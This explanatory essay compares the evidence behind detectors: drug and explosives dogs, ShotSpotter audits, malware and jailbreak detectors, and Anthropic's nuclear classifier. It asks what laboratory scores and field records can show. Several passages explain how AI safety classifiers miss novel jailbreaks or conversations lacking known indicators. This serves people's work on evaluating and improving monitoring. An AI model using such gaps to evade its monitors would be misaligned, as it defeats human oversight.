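The number of alerts is easy to track, and a sudden jump is worth investigating, but a drop can mean either that there is less malware or that the detector is missing more of it. If 10% of apps are malware throughout, the error rates that Haque and colleagues measured imply that LightGBM would flag about 12% of apps at first and 5% in later years. A security team would see fewer alerts and might wrongly conclude that malware had become rarer.

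A rise in the share of texts flagged can also have more than one explanation. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two commercial detectors flagged no research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Researchers may be using AI to write, their own style may have changed, or both.

The distribution of scores can reveal a shift before many cases cross the threshold. Shire and Kim estimate the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. In their first set of comparisons, across many layers, this check caught 92% of the updates that at least doubled or halved the rate, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught more of the damaging updates but cleared only 54% of the rest. Since the stored prompts never change, neither check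 can detect a change in what users write. Scores on live traffic can reveal such a change, but not whether the new high scores belong to harmful conversations. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) similarly advises against relying on a classifier's confidence alone to detect that it has failed.

A team can answer that question with freshly labelled samples, but these must include conversations that raised no alert if they are to reveal missed harm. Labels can also arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus programs' verdicts on an app take about a year to settle, so a team that waits for reliable labels finds out how well its detector worked about a year earlier.

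To avoid labelling new prompts by hand, Piet and colleagues had their jailbreak detector label each week's prompts and retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a detector retrained on human labels, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. But the benefit almost vanished when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly. The dataset also suits the method, because most of its jailbreaks come from popular templates on one website, and these templates recur from day to day. If a completely new attack appears, the detector may label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

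As a safeguard, the researchers built a second monitor that tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It removes the user's request from the prompt, inserts ten known harmful requests in turn, and checks how many kinds of harmful answers a language model gives. At a 1% false positive rate, this monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector. However, it caught some new kinds of attack that the self-trained detector missed.

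## Detection dogs: certification scores and field records

Police forces regularly tested detection dogs long before probes existed, and some of their records of what happened after each alert are public. A dog is also trained on a proxy, because it responds to a smell rather than to the drug or explosive itself.

### What a dog learns to smell

Drugs and explosives give off volatile compounds, chemicals that evaporate easily. *Detection Canine Field Accuracy to Flowers Producing Methyl Benzoate (A Cocaine Odorant)* (Cerreta and Furton, 2014) identifies sweet-smelling methyl benzoate as the active odour of cocaine, the part of its smell that makes a trained dog alert. This discovery led to "pseudo-drug" training aids, which imitate a drug's smell without containing the drug.

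American regulators allow methyl benzoate as a food flavouring, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* that NACDL, a defence lawyers' association, and ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed in support of the defendant in the US Supreme Court case *Florida v. Harris*. Snapdragons, a common garden flower, also emit it, so Cerreta and Furton presented four types to trained dogs in more than 50 trials. None of the dogs alerted to the flowers, and all alerted to cocaine.

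Snapdragons also release other compounds, some in amounts at least as large as methyl benzoate, so the dogs probably needed more than a trace of methyl benzoate in a mixture to alert. The trials suggest that flower beds are unlikely to cause false alerts, but they don't show how the dogs would react to a purer source, such as the flavouring. By the rule of three, 50 trials without an alert are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 6%.

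Training a dog on a pure substance can make it miss mixtures that contain the substance. *Canine Olfaction* describes an experiment with dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When researchers presented four explosive mixtures that contained it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. Dogs trained on mixtures tend to do better.

Dogs can also pick up an accidental cue. *Working Dogs* describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers discovered that the dogs had been relying partly on whether somebody had put a test strip in the urine samples.

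### What a certification trial contains

*Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of test. In a line-up, the dog sniffs a row or circle of containers and makes a separate decision about each one. The tester knows what is in every container, so they can calculate both a detection rate and a false positive rate. In a free search, the dog and handler look for hidden targets in a room or around a vehicle. This is closer to their real work, but nobody can count the harmless smells the dog correctly ignored. Testers can divide the false alerts by the number of harmless items they planted, though the dog may never have come near some of them.

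Those planted items, called distractors, serve as hard negatives for the dog. Good distractors include food and anything else present with the target in training, such as gloves, bags and containers. If only the target boxes contain a plastic bag, a dog can pass the test by finding plastic.

Blank trials, which contain no target, prevent a dog from succeeding by elimination. If every line-up has one target in ten boxes, a dog that has found nothing in the first nine can safely alert at the tenth. Lazarowski and colleagues report that dogs tend to give false alerts at the last position. If some line-ups are empty, this habit lowers the dog's score.

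Blind trials keep the people present from giving the answer away. NACDL and ACLU cite Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and found that the horse had been reacting to tiny movements of the questioner's head. A dog can likewise react when its handler slows down or stares at a suitcase. In a single-blind trial, the assessor knows where the targets are but the handler doesn't, while in a fully double-blind trial nobody in the room knows.

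*Scientific Validation of the Reliability of Detector Dog Teams* (Heller, Almirall and colleagues, 2004) calls for double-blind tests, representative distractors, and certificates that last one year and cover only a specific dog working with a specific handler. An experiment in *You Are Not My Handler!* supports limiting certificates to one pair. Nine dogs found significantly more targets with one handler than with another, and three of them did not work for the second handler at all.

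A dog can also pass a certification test that has very few targets. One American association requires 91.6% accuracy and allows a single miss, which corresponds to finding 11 of 12 targets. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 65% to 99%.

### What handlers believe

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether handlers' expectations affect alerts. Eighteen teams, trained on drugs, explosives or both, each completed two sets of four short searches. In two searches of each set, the researchers falsely told the handler that a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. They put a decoy, either food or a toy, at one of the two marked spots and in one of the two unmarked search areas. None of the areas contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

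The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches. According to NACDL and ACLU, only one team had no alerts. Alerts clustered around the paper, and searches without any alert were more common when there was no paper. Only the handlers could understand the paper, and it influenced where they reported alerts more than the food and toys did.

The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions. The paper seems to have changed only where the alerts occurred and how they were spread over the searches. The average may have stayed the same because the handlers expected to find something in every room. NACDL and ACLU write that the researchers had told the handlers each room might contain up to three targets. The study did not test how many alerts the same teams would have reported in rooms they believed to be empty.

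The study also relied on handlers to report alerts, so it can't fully distinguish dogs that reacted to their handlers from handlers who misread their dogs. Three handlers later admitted to deliberately cueing their dogs at the marked spots. The distinction hardly matters to a person the police search, but a trainer needs to know whether to correct the dog or the handler.

A hobby blog, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), summarises another study that reached the opposite conclusion. The dogs in that study found the target scents whatever their handlers believed. False alerts increased with the handlers' beliefs, but not by a statistically significant amount. That isn't much evidence against an effect, since a small study can easily miss a real one. UC Davis Health (2011) called for further research when it announced the experiment by Lit and colleagues.

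### Explosives dogs under Standard 092

Standard 092 is an American national standard, published in 2022, for training and certifying explosives dogs. To pass, a team must find 90% of the targets with a false alert rate below 10%. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) gave the standard's tests to 56 working teams from police forces, government and private companies.

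Each team went to an office building in the Southwest, a university in the Southeast or a prison in the West. Over two days, they searched for the six explosives the standard requires in rooms, parcels, luggage and line-ups, and on the outsides of vehicles. They also did searches designed to resemble real operations. The table leaves out the line-ups.

| Site | Standard: targets found | Standard: false alerts | Realistic searches: targets found | Realistic searches: false alerts |
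|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 38% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Southeast | 72% | 13% | 65% | 15% |
| West | 42% | 9% | 30% | 13% |

None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day would have passed. The best team found 88% of the targets with 6% false alerts, and 46 teams found less than 70%.

Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the southeastern teams were simply more willing to call an alert, which is like lowering a classifier's threshold. The likelihood ratios fit this explanation fairly well, since the detection rate in the standard's searches was about 6.3 times the false alert rate in the Southwest and 5.5 times in the Southeast. An alert was therefore about equally informative at both sites, but the southwestern teams missed more than twice as many explosives.

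Results also depended heavily on the explosive. The explosives' names are secret, so they are identified by number. Teams found Explosive 2 in 64% to 87% of cases, depending on the site, while Explosive 6 had the lowest detection rate at all three sites. Four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, at certification. In the Southwest, detection of Explosive 5 rose from 8% on the first day to 50% on the second, which suggests that even brief exposure improves detection substantially.

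Karpinsky and colleagues attribute much of the variation to training material. They infer this from the pattern of results, without comparing the teams' training records. Other explanations are possible; handlers may have been less nervous on the second day, for example. In the West, detection of Explosive 2 fell from 92% to 35% overnight, which more exposure can't explain.

Packaging also made a large difference. In the Southwest, the researchers taped the parcels shut, and on the first day the teams found Explosive 4 in only 5% of cases. Many handlers said they normally trained with open boxes. On the second day, the teams found it in 67% of cases, though only 12 of the original 20 teams took that test. In the Southeast, where the boxes were folded shut without tape, teams found it in 70% of cases on the first day and 100% on the second.

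Dogs falsely alerted most often to Sharpie markers and anti-static bags. Trainers use the markers to label their samples and the bags to store explosives, so some dogs had probably learned to alert to the smell of these training materials as well as to explosives.

The researchers conclude that certification results "may predict" success in real operations. They base this on a comparison between the standard's tests and the realistic searches:

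| Targets found in the standard's tests | Average in those tests | Average in realistic searches |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% (8 teams) | 79% | 86% |
| 36–50% (21 teams) | 43% | 38% |
| 35% or less (15 teams) | 25% | 29% |

The ranking carried over well, but the two tests had a great deal in common. The same researchers ran both at the same sites on the same two days. The trials were only single-blind, so an assessor who unintentionally gave away a location could have improved both scores. Each team had only four or five targets in the realistic searches, which makes a perfect score there less impressive. Because no team passed, the study can't show how well a team that meets the standard performs, in these searches or in real ones.

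### What police found after an alert

The most detailed field record comes from Australia. In 2002, New South Wales (NSW) gave its police wider powers to screen people with drug dogs and had its Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, monitor the first two years. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) records 10,211 alerts by 17 dogs, mostly at railway stations and in pubs and clubs. Police searched almost everyone the dogs picked out and found illegal drugs in 26% of cases.

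The dogs trained every week, and the police dog unit tested them every three months. Even so, the share of alerts that led to drugs ranged from 7% for one dog to 56% for another. The 7% comes from only 57 alerts, but two of the busiest dogs also differed by more than chance can explain, with 27% of one dog's 2,205 alerts leading to drugs and 12% of the other's 1,259.

The dogs may have differed in skill or worked in different places. Police found drugs after 39% of alerts at dance parties and 23% in licensed premises. In January 2004, they found drugs in 245 of 414 searches (59%) at the Big Day Out, a music festival in Sydney. A dog that often worked at festivals would have a better record than an equally good dog that worked in suburban pubs.

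Later figures from the state are second-hand. NACDL and ACLU cite a newspaper report that police found nothing after 11,248 of 14,102 alerts in 2011, or about 80%. *Drug Detection Dogs Reportedly Providing False Leads*, an article by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, says that more than 60% of searches in 2013 found no drugs. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the dogs or the crowds changed.

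The Chicago Tribune analysed traffic stops by suburban police in the United States from 2007 to 2009. NACDL and ACLU report that in these stops, officers found drugs or drug equipment after 44% of alerts overall, but after only 27% when the driver was Hispanic. This difference could have arisen because handlers expected to find drugs on Hispanic drivers and cued their dogs accordingly, or because those drivers carried drugs less often.

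### When a search finds nothing

When a dog alerts and police find no drugs, the dog may have made a mistake, or it may have smelled residual odour that a drug left on skin or clothing. NSW Police argued that their dogs were about 70% accurate. They reached this figure by also counting an alert as correct when police found nothing but the person admitted some contact with drugs, which happened in almost 60% of unsuccessful searches.

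The NSW Ombudsman rejected the figure as a measure of accuracy. Some people had admitted to using drugs weeks, months or more than a year earlier, which was unlikely to explain a smell. Another 21% of the admissions in an audit came from people who said they had been, or might have been, near others who were smoking. The police maintained that no scientific evidence showed that dogs would alert to such people, although officers regularly explained alerts by citing cannabis smoke. The law also concerned people who were carrying drugs, and it is not an offence to smell of them.

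The admissions also lack a comparison group, because the police didn't ask the people whom the dogs ignored about contact with drugs. Many of them could presumably have reported some contact too. In a national survey from 2001, 35.5% of Australians in their twenties had used illegal drugs in the previous year.

Handlers may have been teaching the dogs to respond to residual odour. The police said that they fed a dog after an alert only once the person confirmed having drugs, but the Ombudsman's observers saw handlers feed their dogs after almost every alert, usually before anyone knew the result of the search. A dog rewarded this way is trained on its mistakes as if they were correct, like the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues retrained on its own labels. One handler who had been told to stop the practice thought the change was confusing her dog.

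Legal medicines are another possible source of alerts. Police found methadone, which doctors prescribe to people addicted to heroin, after 19 alerts. Of the 12 cases with a fuller report, 10 had no other recorded reason for the alert. The police accepted that dogs might respond to a medicine that shares a component with an illegal drug.

Sometimes the dog was right but the search missed the drugs. One handler told the Ombudsman's staff that officers had searched a man carrying a bread roll and let him go. The handler insisted on looking inside the roll and found about 10 grams of drugs. Other people may have dropped their drugs when they saw the dog coming. Field records count all of these cases as errors by the dog.

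Missed drugs usually leave no record, because if a dog walks past someone with cocaine in a pocket, nobody searches that person. The NSW police also didn't record how many people the dogs had screened.

### What each kind of record can establish

A certification trial can measure a detection rate and a false positive rate, because the testers know where the targets are. The results apply to the dog and handler tested, with the odours, quantities and packages used. A field record mainly measures precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends on how many people carry drugs.

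Certification scores and field records can therefore differ without contradicting each other. A drug dog that only just meets the rates in Standard 092 would alert to 90% of people who carry drugs and 10% of those who don't. If 4% of the crowd carry drugs, about 27% of its alerts will be correct, close to the overall figure in New South Wales. If 14% carry them, 59% will be correct, as at the music festival. These matches don't show that the NSW dogs were that good, because a worse dog could produce the same record in a crowd where more people carry drugs.

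Field records would be more useful if they counted everyone screened. NACDL and ACLU describe a two-day operation in Florida in which police stopped about 1,330 vehicles at roadblocks, searched only the 28 to which two dogs had alerted, and made one arrest for possession. If every alert without an arrest is counted as false, about 4% of the alerts were correct, but the false positive rate was only 2%. A second dog may add little protection against false alerts if both dogs respond to the same residual odour.

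Even that record leaves the detection rate unknown. To measure it, testers could hide known targets among real luggage or parcels during ordinary work, without telling the handlers. Measuring how often dogs miss drugs that people are carrying would require searching a random sample of people the dogs did not alert to. Police in New South Wales cannot legally do this, because they need reasonable suspicion before a search.

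The Ombudsman suggested that accreditation could require a minimum share of a dog's alerts to lead to drugs, with retraining for any dog that falls short. This would add field results to the test, but a single minimum would penalise dogs that work where few people carry drugs. Comparing dogs that have worked in the same places, or sending several dogs through the same crowd, would be fairer.

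## What alerts in real use have shown

The New South Wales Ombudsman could count what police found after more than 10,000 alerts by drug dogs. Nobody outside Anthropic can make a similar count for alerts from the company's nuclear classifier. The company's August 2025 announcement of the classifier gave exact results from a laboratory test but only a few examples from real use. Gunshot sensors have a fuller public record than the classifier, because cities pay for them and auditors have examined what police found after the alerts.

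### The nuclear classifier's test score

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models, or attacking them to find weaknesses. They used what they learned to write the list of risk indicators, and kept its secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic. To test the classifier, Anthropic's staff used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. They ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

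The NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test. A prompt written to be concerning probably contains the listed indicators, so the test mainly measures how well the classifier recognises them. The repeated rounds of testing may also have raised the score, if Anthropic reused prompts that had already guided its changes to the classifier.

The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios first described the other 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, then corrected its story to say that they were harmful conversations it had missed. The difference matters because a 5.2% false positive rate would have made the classifier almost useless for detecting something as rare as weapons development.

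Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. Let c be the share of prompts that were concerning. The only errors were the missed 5.2% of these, and errors made up 3.8% of all labels, so

0.052 × c = 0.038

which gives c ≈ 0.73. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore concerning. With 300 prompts, just under the total that FedScoop gives, about 219 would be concerning and 81 harmless. By the calculation behind the rule of three, no alerts on 81 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3.6%. These numbers are inferences from rounded figures, not counts that Anthropic has published.

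The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The evidence for each of these groups is even weaker than for harmless prompts overall. If a third of the 81 prompts were educational, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of nuclear coursework would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them. The detection rate is better established, with a Wilson interval of about 91% to 97% based on 219 prompts, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test.

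### The nuclear classifier on Claude's traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. It found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the test data, which consisted of clear examples, but says the classifier still performed well.

When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these false alarms with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context plausibly helps because a question about how quickly a country could enrich uranium may look suspicious alone, but dozens of similar questions on the day of an air strike are probably from people following the news.

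Like any second stage, this review can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier missed. It could also clear a real attempt that resembled the news-related conversations around it. Anthropic doesn't say how many alerts the review corrected, or whether anyone checked the cleared conversations for mistakes.

Some of the correct alerts came from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing its systems with deliberately concerning prompts. This resembled a blind trial, because the red teamers didn't know the classifier was running and couldn't have adjusted their prompts to suit it. But Anthropic doesn't report how many such prompts they sent, so these alerts show that the classifier can catch planted cases in real traffic, not how often it does. Professional testers may also write more openly than someone trying to hide a weapons project.

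Anthropic's post gives no precision, detection rate or false positive rate from real use. Cunningham and colleagues published a flag rate for other Claude safeguards, but it doesn't separate correct alerts from false ones. "Performed well" could describe a classifier with a few false alarms for each correct alert or one with hundreds, depending on what Anthropic considers acceptable.

### What police found after gunshot alerts

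ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells to police, uses microphones placed around a city. Software picks out loud, sudden sounds and locates each one from the times and angles at which it reached the sensors. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within a minute of the sound. The proxy for gunfire is a bang with the acoustic pattern of a gunshot. Fireworks are the best-known other source of similar bangs, but backfiring cars and construction work can make them too.

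The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Among the alerts with a recorded outcome, the share is 10.9%.

These percentages don't measure precision. A shooter can leave before the police arrive, and officers then have no evidence of a crime to record. Officers coded 70.5% of the alerts with an outcome as "Other Police Service", which doesn't show whether anyone fired a gun. The count can also be too high, because the inspectors included homicides that did not involve guns. Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general responsible for the study, said it was "not about technological accuracy", according to EFF's *Chicago Inspector General Police Use ShotSpotter to Justify Illegal Stop-and-Frisks*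 (2021).

If fireworks caused most of the unsuccessful searches, the share of alerts with evidence should drop around Independence Day. In July 2020 it was 10.5%, above the average, and the lowest share was 7.2% in January 2021. Fireworks could still be a major cause, because SoundThinking's reviewers may be stricter in July and shootings may also be more common then.

New York's police sort alerts into more informative categories. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, examined 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%), for example because the sound came from firecrackers. They could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

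SoundThinking (2024) replied that missing evidence does not prove a false alarm. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay in the car. A shooter may also pick up casings to avoid being traced. Many shots hit nobody, witnesses may refuse to talk to the police, and cameras don't cover every street. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed incidents and said that even an untrained listener could recognise gunfire in them.

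The reply is right about the 771 unconfirmed alerts, but it doesn't show that they were correct. Precision in June 2023 was between 13%, if all of them were false, and 95%, if all were real gunfire. The recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts may well have been correct, but the company chose the recordings, so they can't show how many. A random sample of recordings would be better evidence, although a firework that fooled SoundThinking's reviewer might fool an independent listener too.

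### How a detector can be "97% accurate"

SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company paid Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, to check these claims. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reports an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, with 0.36% of that year's 270,367 alerts counted as false.

These figures depend on police departments reporting errors to SoundThinking, which then decides whether each was really an error. If officers find nothing and nobody reports a mistake, the alert counts as correct. New York's unconfirmed alerts would mostly count as correct under this rule, but the Comptroller's measure does not count them as successes. Even the 5% of alerts that New York's police judged unfounded is about 14 times the 0.36% in Edgeworth's count, though the periods and places differ.

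Edgeworth tested whether underreporting could affect measured accuracy. For the departments that reported the fewest potential errors, it raised reporting to the level of the department at the 10th percentile and assumed that every added report was a genuine error. Measured accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this only corrects for departments that report unusually little. If most departments rarely report false alarms because they can't prove them, the 10th percentile and the average are both too low.

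Complaints would be an equally poor guide to an AI classifier's false positive rate. Biologists or security researchers may complain when a chatbot refuses their legitimate requests, but many won't bother. If the classifier only flags a conversation for later review, the user may never know to complain.

New York's contract uses a different measure of performance:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other sounds)

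The score behind the 90% target counts false alerts as well as correct ones, so it is not a detection rate. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 dismissed ones, so the score was 105/135, or 78%. If SoundThinking had also sent police to 165 fireworks displays that month, the score would have been 270/300, which meets the target. The New York City Comptroller's office objects in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gives the company an incentive to over-report and does not penalize false alerts.

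The count of missed shootings under the contract can also be too low, because the police usually learn of them from 911 calls or patrols. SoundThinking itself says that 75% to 80% of gunfire in New York goes unreported to 911. If that is true, nobody records most of the shots that the sensors miss.

Estimates of unreported gunfire can be biased in either direction, however. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution study that put the unreported share at 88%, but the study used ShotSpotter data, so any false alert without a 911 call would look like an unreported shooting. Of the 122 shootings that New York's police confirmed in June 2023, only 27% had no 911 call. That figure is biased low because a 911 call was one of the things that could confirm a shooting.

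Controlled tests could settle some of this. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that developers of such methods are supposed to run validation tests and measure error rates, and that SoundThinking has largely failed to. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places without telling the company's reviewers which was which, much as testers of detection dogs hide explosives and distractors.

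### Later audits

*Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), by Pittsburgh's City Controller, compares sensor alerts with 911 calls about gunfire. Police judged 25% of the alerts and 24% of the calls unfounded, and wrote a report after 16% of the alerts and 14% of the calls. By these records, sensors and callers are about equally reliable. The same police force recorded both sets of outcomes with the same codes, so a habit such as rarely searching for casings would affect both.

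The City Controller also describes 63% of the alerts as "productive", compared with 61% of the calls. But this category includes cases where officers decided no report was needed, which made up 45% of outcomes in both groups. Without them, the productive share falls to about 18% for alerts and 16% for calls. When an officer arrives, hears nothing and leaves without writing a report, the original sound may have been a gunshot or a firework.

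Other cities' records support even fewer conclusions. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) evaluated a pilot in Fayetteville, North Carolina, but the available records didn't show whether officers had confirmed the gunfire. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, police looked for casings, witnesses, video and hospital patients but could not confirm 620 of 791 alerts (78%, though the department gave the figure as 76%), according to The New Bedford Light's *Only 24% of New Bedford ShotSpotter alerts confirmed as gunshots*. Fireworks also set off an alert there on the Fourth of July, four days after the city's contract had ended.

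Gizmodo's *The NYPD's Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* describes a public defenders' analysis of more than 75,000 New York alerts since 2015, of which police had confirmed 16.57%. This percentage is more precise than the Comptroller's because the sample is larger, but it doesn't show what happened in the unconfirmed cases, so it can't justify the headline.

San José, California, shows that a record of alerts is much more informative when a smaller share of them is undetermined. The city used sensors from another company, Flock Safety. According to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*, police confirmed half of the 123 alerts in the first four months and found that 34% were false. After Flock recalibrated the sensors in July 2023, police confirmed 81% of alerts and found that 7% were false. The last column below counts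 every undetermined alert first as false and then as correct.

| | Confirmed | False | Undetermined | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13–95% |
| San José, before recalibration | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50–66% |
| San José, after recalibration | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81–93% |

The two ranges for San José don't overlap, so if the police classified the other alerts correctly, precision rose regardless of what caused the undetermined ones. It may have risen because Flock made the sensors less sensitive, in which case they would also miss more gunfire. To check this, a city needs to record misses. The City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report* (2024) includes a count of false negatives among its 270 incidents. The table can't show which company's product is better, because police in the two cities may have investigated alerts differently.

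### Finding misses through independent records

The most useful evidence about missed gunfire comes from a 12-month pilot in Durham, North Carolina. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) reports 1,447 notifications of gunfire in the pilot area, of which police confirmed 282.

| Source of notification | Share of all notifications | Share of confirmed gunfire |
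|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 57% | 26% |
| Sensors and 911 | 15% | 34% |
| 911 only | 28% | 40% |

These percentages imply that police confirmed about 9% of the notifications that came only from sensors, 28% of those only from 911, and 44% of those from both. Callers can tell officers where to look and what happened, so part of the difference may come from easier confirmation rather than fewer false alarms.

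The 911 calls can also be used to estimate the sensors' detection rate. Calls led police to 74% of the confirmed gunfire, and 34% of the confirmed gunfire had both a call and a sensor alert. The sensors therefore detected about 46% (34/74) of the confirmed gunfire that callers reported. This estimate doesn't depend on how many of the sensors' alerts were correct.

A similar figure comes from the 52 known incidents in which a shot wounded or killed someone. The sensors alerted for 26 of them, or 50% (Wilson interval 37% to 63%), while people called 911 for 50. These incidents can be used to check what the sensors miss because an injury usually leads to a police or hospital record whether or not a sensor reacts. Some of the shots may have been indoors, where the system isn't meant to detect them, and police may have learned of many incidents through the 911 calls, which would favour the callers.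 Even so, a detection rate near 50% is hard to reconcile with what "97% accurate" suggests.

An AI company could use a second detector in place of the 911 calls. If reviewers confirm 80 harmful conversations that the second detector found, and the first had flagged 40 of them, the first has a detection rate of about 50% on that group. The estimate will be too high if both detectors look for the same indicators, because they will tend to catch and miss the same conversations.

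### Measuring errors in use

Without an independent source, a developer can review alerts, sample conversations that raised no alert, and plant known cases. In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000,000 conversations in a month and flags 2,000.

Reviewers read 400 randomly chosen alerts and find 100 harmful conversations, 280 harmless ones and 20 that they can't decide about. Precision in the sample is therefore between 25% and 30%. If the undecided conversations are harmless, about 500 of the month's alerts are correct and 1,500 are false. Since nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is about 1,500 in 1,000,000, or 0.15%. The developer can calculate this rate because it knows how many conversations the classifier screened, whereas the police in New South Wales did not record how many screenings their dogs did.

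Reading more alerts would make these figures more precise but wouldn't reveal any harmful conversations the detector missed. Reviewers therefore also read 3,000 random conversations from the 998,000 that raised no alert, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to about 1,000 of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 33% (500 of 1,500) to 100%. To show that it is at least 90%, reviewers would need to read about 54,000 unflagged conversations without finding any harm.

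Reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. If a reviewer wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three apparent misses. Scaled up to all the unflagged traffic, these would suggest about 1,000 missed cases when there may be none. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. Reviewers should also see flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together and unmarked, because knowing that a classifier raised an alert could influence their judgement, as the paper markers influenced the dog handlers.

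Reviewers can save work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 18,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read a random 1,800 of them and find 12 that are harmful. They read one in ten, so the group contains about 120 harmful conversations, and the detection rate is probably no higher than 500 in 620, or 81%. But the other 980,000 conversations, which scored lower, could contain many more. A harmful conversation that lacks the proxy altogether would probably be among them, and this method would rarely find it.

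Planted cases can test whether a classifier relies on indicators that merely correlate with harm. For example, a developer might write 200 harmful conversations and send them through the live system without telling the people who review its alerts. Half contain the indicators that the classifier learned, and half express the same intent without them. If the classifier catches 95 of the 100 conversations with the indicators and 55 of the 100 without them, its overall detection rate is 75%, but that figure depends on the even split the developer chose. If real offenders mostly avoid the indicators, the detection rate in use will be closer to 55%.

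Planted conversations are also only as realistic as their writers can make them. If red teamers work from the same list of indicators as the classifier's developers, a good result may simply repeat the laboratory score. Whenever reviewers find a real miss, the developer can use it to write more realistic planted cases. The developer should exclude all planted cases when calculating precision, since 150 extra correct alerts would make the classifier look more precise on real users than it is.

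## What evidence justifies acting on an alert

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered whether police can rely on a drug dog's training and test results, or whether they also need a record of its alerts in the field. Developers of AI detectors face a similar problem because they often have good laboratory scores but little field data.

### Florida v. Harris

According to the opinion published by FindLaw, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Florida in June 2006 because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking, had an open beer and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, then alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again. Aldo alerted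 at the driver's door again, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

American police can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Harris argued that Aldo's alert wasn't reliable enough to give police probable cause. Aldo's certificate had expired, and Wheetley kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so nobody could work out how often Aldo's alerts led to searches that found nothing.

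Florida's Supreme Court agreed with Harris. It required the state to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of what they meant, evidence about the handler's experience, and field records that included alerts after which police found nothing. The court thought field records could show whether the handler was cueing the dog or the dog was alerting to residual odour. Under this rule, an officer who didn't keep full records could never rely on the dog.

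The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges should weigh all the circumstances instead of working through a fixed list. A judge can presume that a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. The defendant can challenge the training, the test or the particular alert. Harris had not disputed Aldo's training in the trial court, so he lost. Florida's court then withdrew its earlier opinion, according to Justia's *Harris v. State*.

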